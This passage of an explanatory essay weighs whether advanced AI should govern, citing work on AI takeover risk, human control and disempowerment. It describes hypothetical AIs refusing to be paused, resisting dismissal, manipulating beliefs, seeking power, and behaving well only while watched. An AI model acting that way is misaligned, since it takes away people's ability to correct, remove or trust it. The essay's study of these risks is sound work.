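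An AI could let people dismiss it even if they couldn't force it to, but good character alone wouldn't guarantee that it would. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) starts from a modern version of Aristotle's ethics, in which intelligent beings flourish by pursuing ambitious projects with confidence and a sense of their own dignity. Such beings resist arbitrary interference. We admire this in people, but it could be disastrous in an extremely powerful AI. An obedient AI would avoid this problem, but it would also follow bad orders.

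Giving an AI the goal of empowering people doesn't guarantee that people will keep control. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an AI that tries to increase people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and to share that ability fairly. The researchers expect many desirable effects, but acknowledge that the AI might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let them pause it. If the AI gives people a lot of power, pausing it would take some of that power away, so its goal would give it a reason to refuse. Rost leaves open the more hopeful possibility that a very capable AI would choose to accept correction to keep people's trust.

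In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed an ideal called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. The best future under AI control might be one in which the AI pursued this ideal, kept improving its understanding of it and never sought power for itself. Nobody knows how to build such a system. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so the AI would always have a reason to seek it.

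Benevolence might rule out a takeover. People spend much of their lives trying to gain more control over their circumstances, for example by saving money, studying or looking after their health. If they would still want to direct their own future after careful thought, an AI that took charge forever would deny them something central, even if it gave them everything else. An AI that understood them would leave many decisions to them. But people may want control mostly because it keeps them safe and comfortable, and those who already had safety and comfort might not miss it.

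### Controlling what matters without controlling the AI

Chin and colleagues offer a middle position, which is that people can control what they care about without controlling the AI itself. A shepherd with a dog doesn't command each sheep but still gets the flock home. Control in their sense, setting goals and reaching them, has four conditions:

- People can set goals and change them later.
- They can find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on it, again and again.
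- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and systems they rely on have goals that fit reasonably well with theirs.

Suppose the cooperative wants a clean stream. Its members need to be able to set a limit on pollution and tighten it if the fish keep dying. They need the authority to stop the spraying, and people or another service to protect the crop while it is stopped. They also need someone to test the water, and an advisory service that isn't trying to sell them pesticide. They don't need to understand how that service reaches its recommendations, but if it also provides the only water tests, they can't tell whether the stream is clean.

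This is a practical standard for the AI systems people use now. It stops being useful for a system that could defeat any attempt at oversight, because no amount of control over human institutions would then protect people's goals, as Chin and colleagues accept. It also doesn't settle the dispute with Sparrow. A slave with a reliably indulgent master may set goals and achieve them year after year, and so seems to meet the definition of being in control, but Sparrow would say the slave only has permission.

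Sienicki and Sienicki argue that losing control becomes dangerous when the loss is permanent. People could be numerous and prosperous but still permanently disempowered if they lost their influence and had no realistic way to get it back. On this view, a society can let AI do a great deal as long as people can still change the arrangement.

Rost suggests that a society might try to avoid crossing that line by giving the AI a limited job with results people can judge, having several AI systems check one another and requiring regular renewal of the AI's mandate. Rost also expects such limits to weaken. Lawmakers who are impressed by the AI's work may give it more to do, a crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and problems in one area tend to spill over into others. The society can realistically refuse renewal only if someone else could do the job by then.

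### When people no longer need one another

People could also lose something important even if they kept control. The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* that the biggest effects of advanced AI will come from tools that serve people's interests so well that people gradually stop needing one another. In the cooperative, a farmer with a sick crop used to phone a neighbor, who might need help with a tractor the next week. The service gives better answers, and the farmer never has to return the favor. Each farmer gains from using it, but over the years the neighbors have fewer reasons to talk, put up with one another or make up after a quarrel.

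Williams calls his account speculative, and the evidence is still thin. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and to socialize less with other people. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused the difference, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

Needing other people also has a bad side. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers studied American states that began to let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, and estimated that domestic violence fell by about 30%. Even some spouses who stayed may have been safer, because their partners knew they could go. AI that gave people money, advice and company could free many more from relationships they endure only because they have to. But others might lose friendships they formed only because they needed help.

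### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts: whether an AI would govern better, whether it would stay benevolent, and whether people could take back control. Others are about values, such as whether self-rule matters for its own sake and whether one generation may give it up for all later ones.

Suppose the results of rule by a good AI would be worth 50 points more than those of human rule, and the results of rule by a bad AI that nobody could remove would be worth 1,000 points less. Someone who cares only about results should accept AI rule if the chance of getting the bad ruler is below about 4.8%. Someone who also values self-rule itself at 20 points should accept only if the chance is below about 2.9%, and someone who values it at 50 should never accept. If the chance is 10%, all three should refuse. People who value self-rule very differently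 can therefore agree to refuse for now, as long as they think the risk is high. If the handover could be reversed, the first two could accept a higher risk.

Many people seem to value control for its own sake. In a 2014 study by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, most participants were willing to give up some expected earnings to make a decision themselves rather than delegate it. But the stakes were small, and participants controlled their own decisions, whereas a single voter in a large country has almost no influence over who governs. Under AI rule, voters would therefore mainly lose the ability to remove a government together and the knowledge that no ruler is permanently above them.

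Arguments can still change people's minds about questions of value. Someone who cares only about results might ask whether they would accept an arrangement like Spears's themselves in exchange for a higher income. Someone who puts self-rule first might ask how many children's lives self-rule is worth. Even Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see that prospect as a threat.

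The factual case for AI rule would be weaker if AI systems behaved well only while people could check and correct them. It would be stronger if AI systems repeatedly accepted corrections that set back their own goals, and if researchers could read those goals directly and found that they stayed the same when nobody was watching. A city could let an AI system run its budget for two years while independent statisticians recorded the results. This trial would show how well the system governs while the city can still dismiss it, but not what it would do if the city lost that power.
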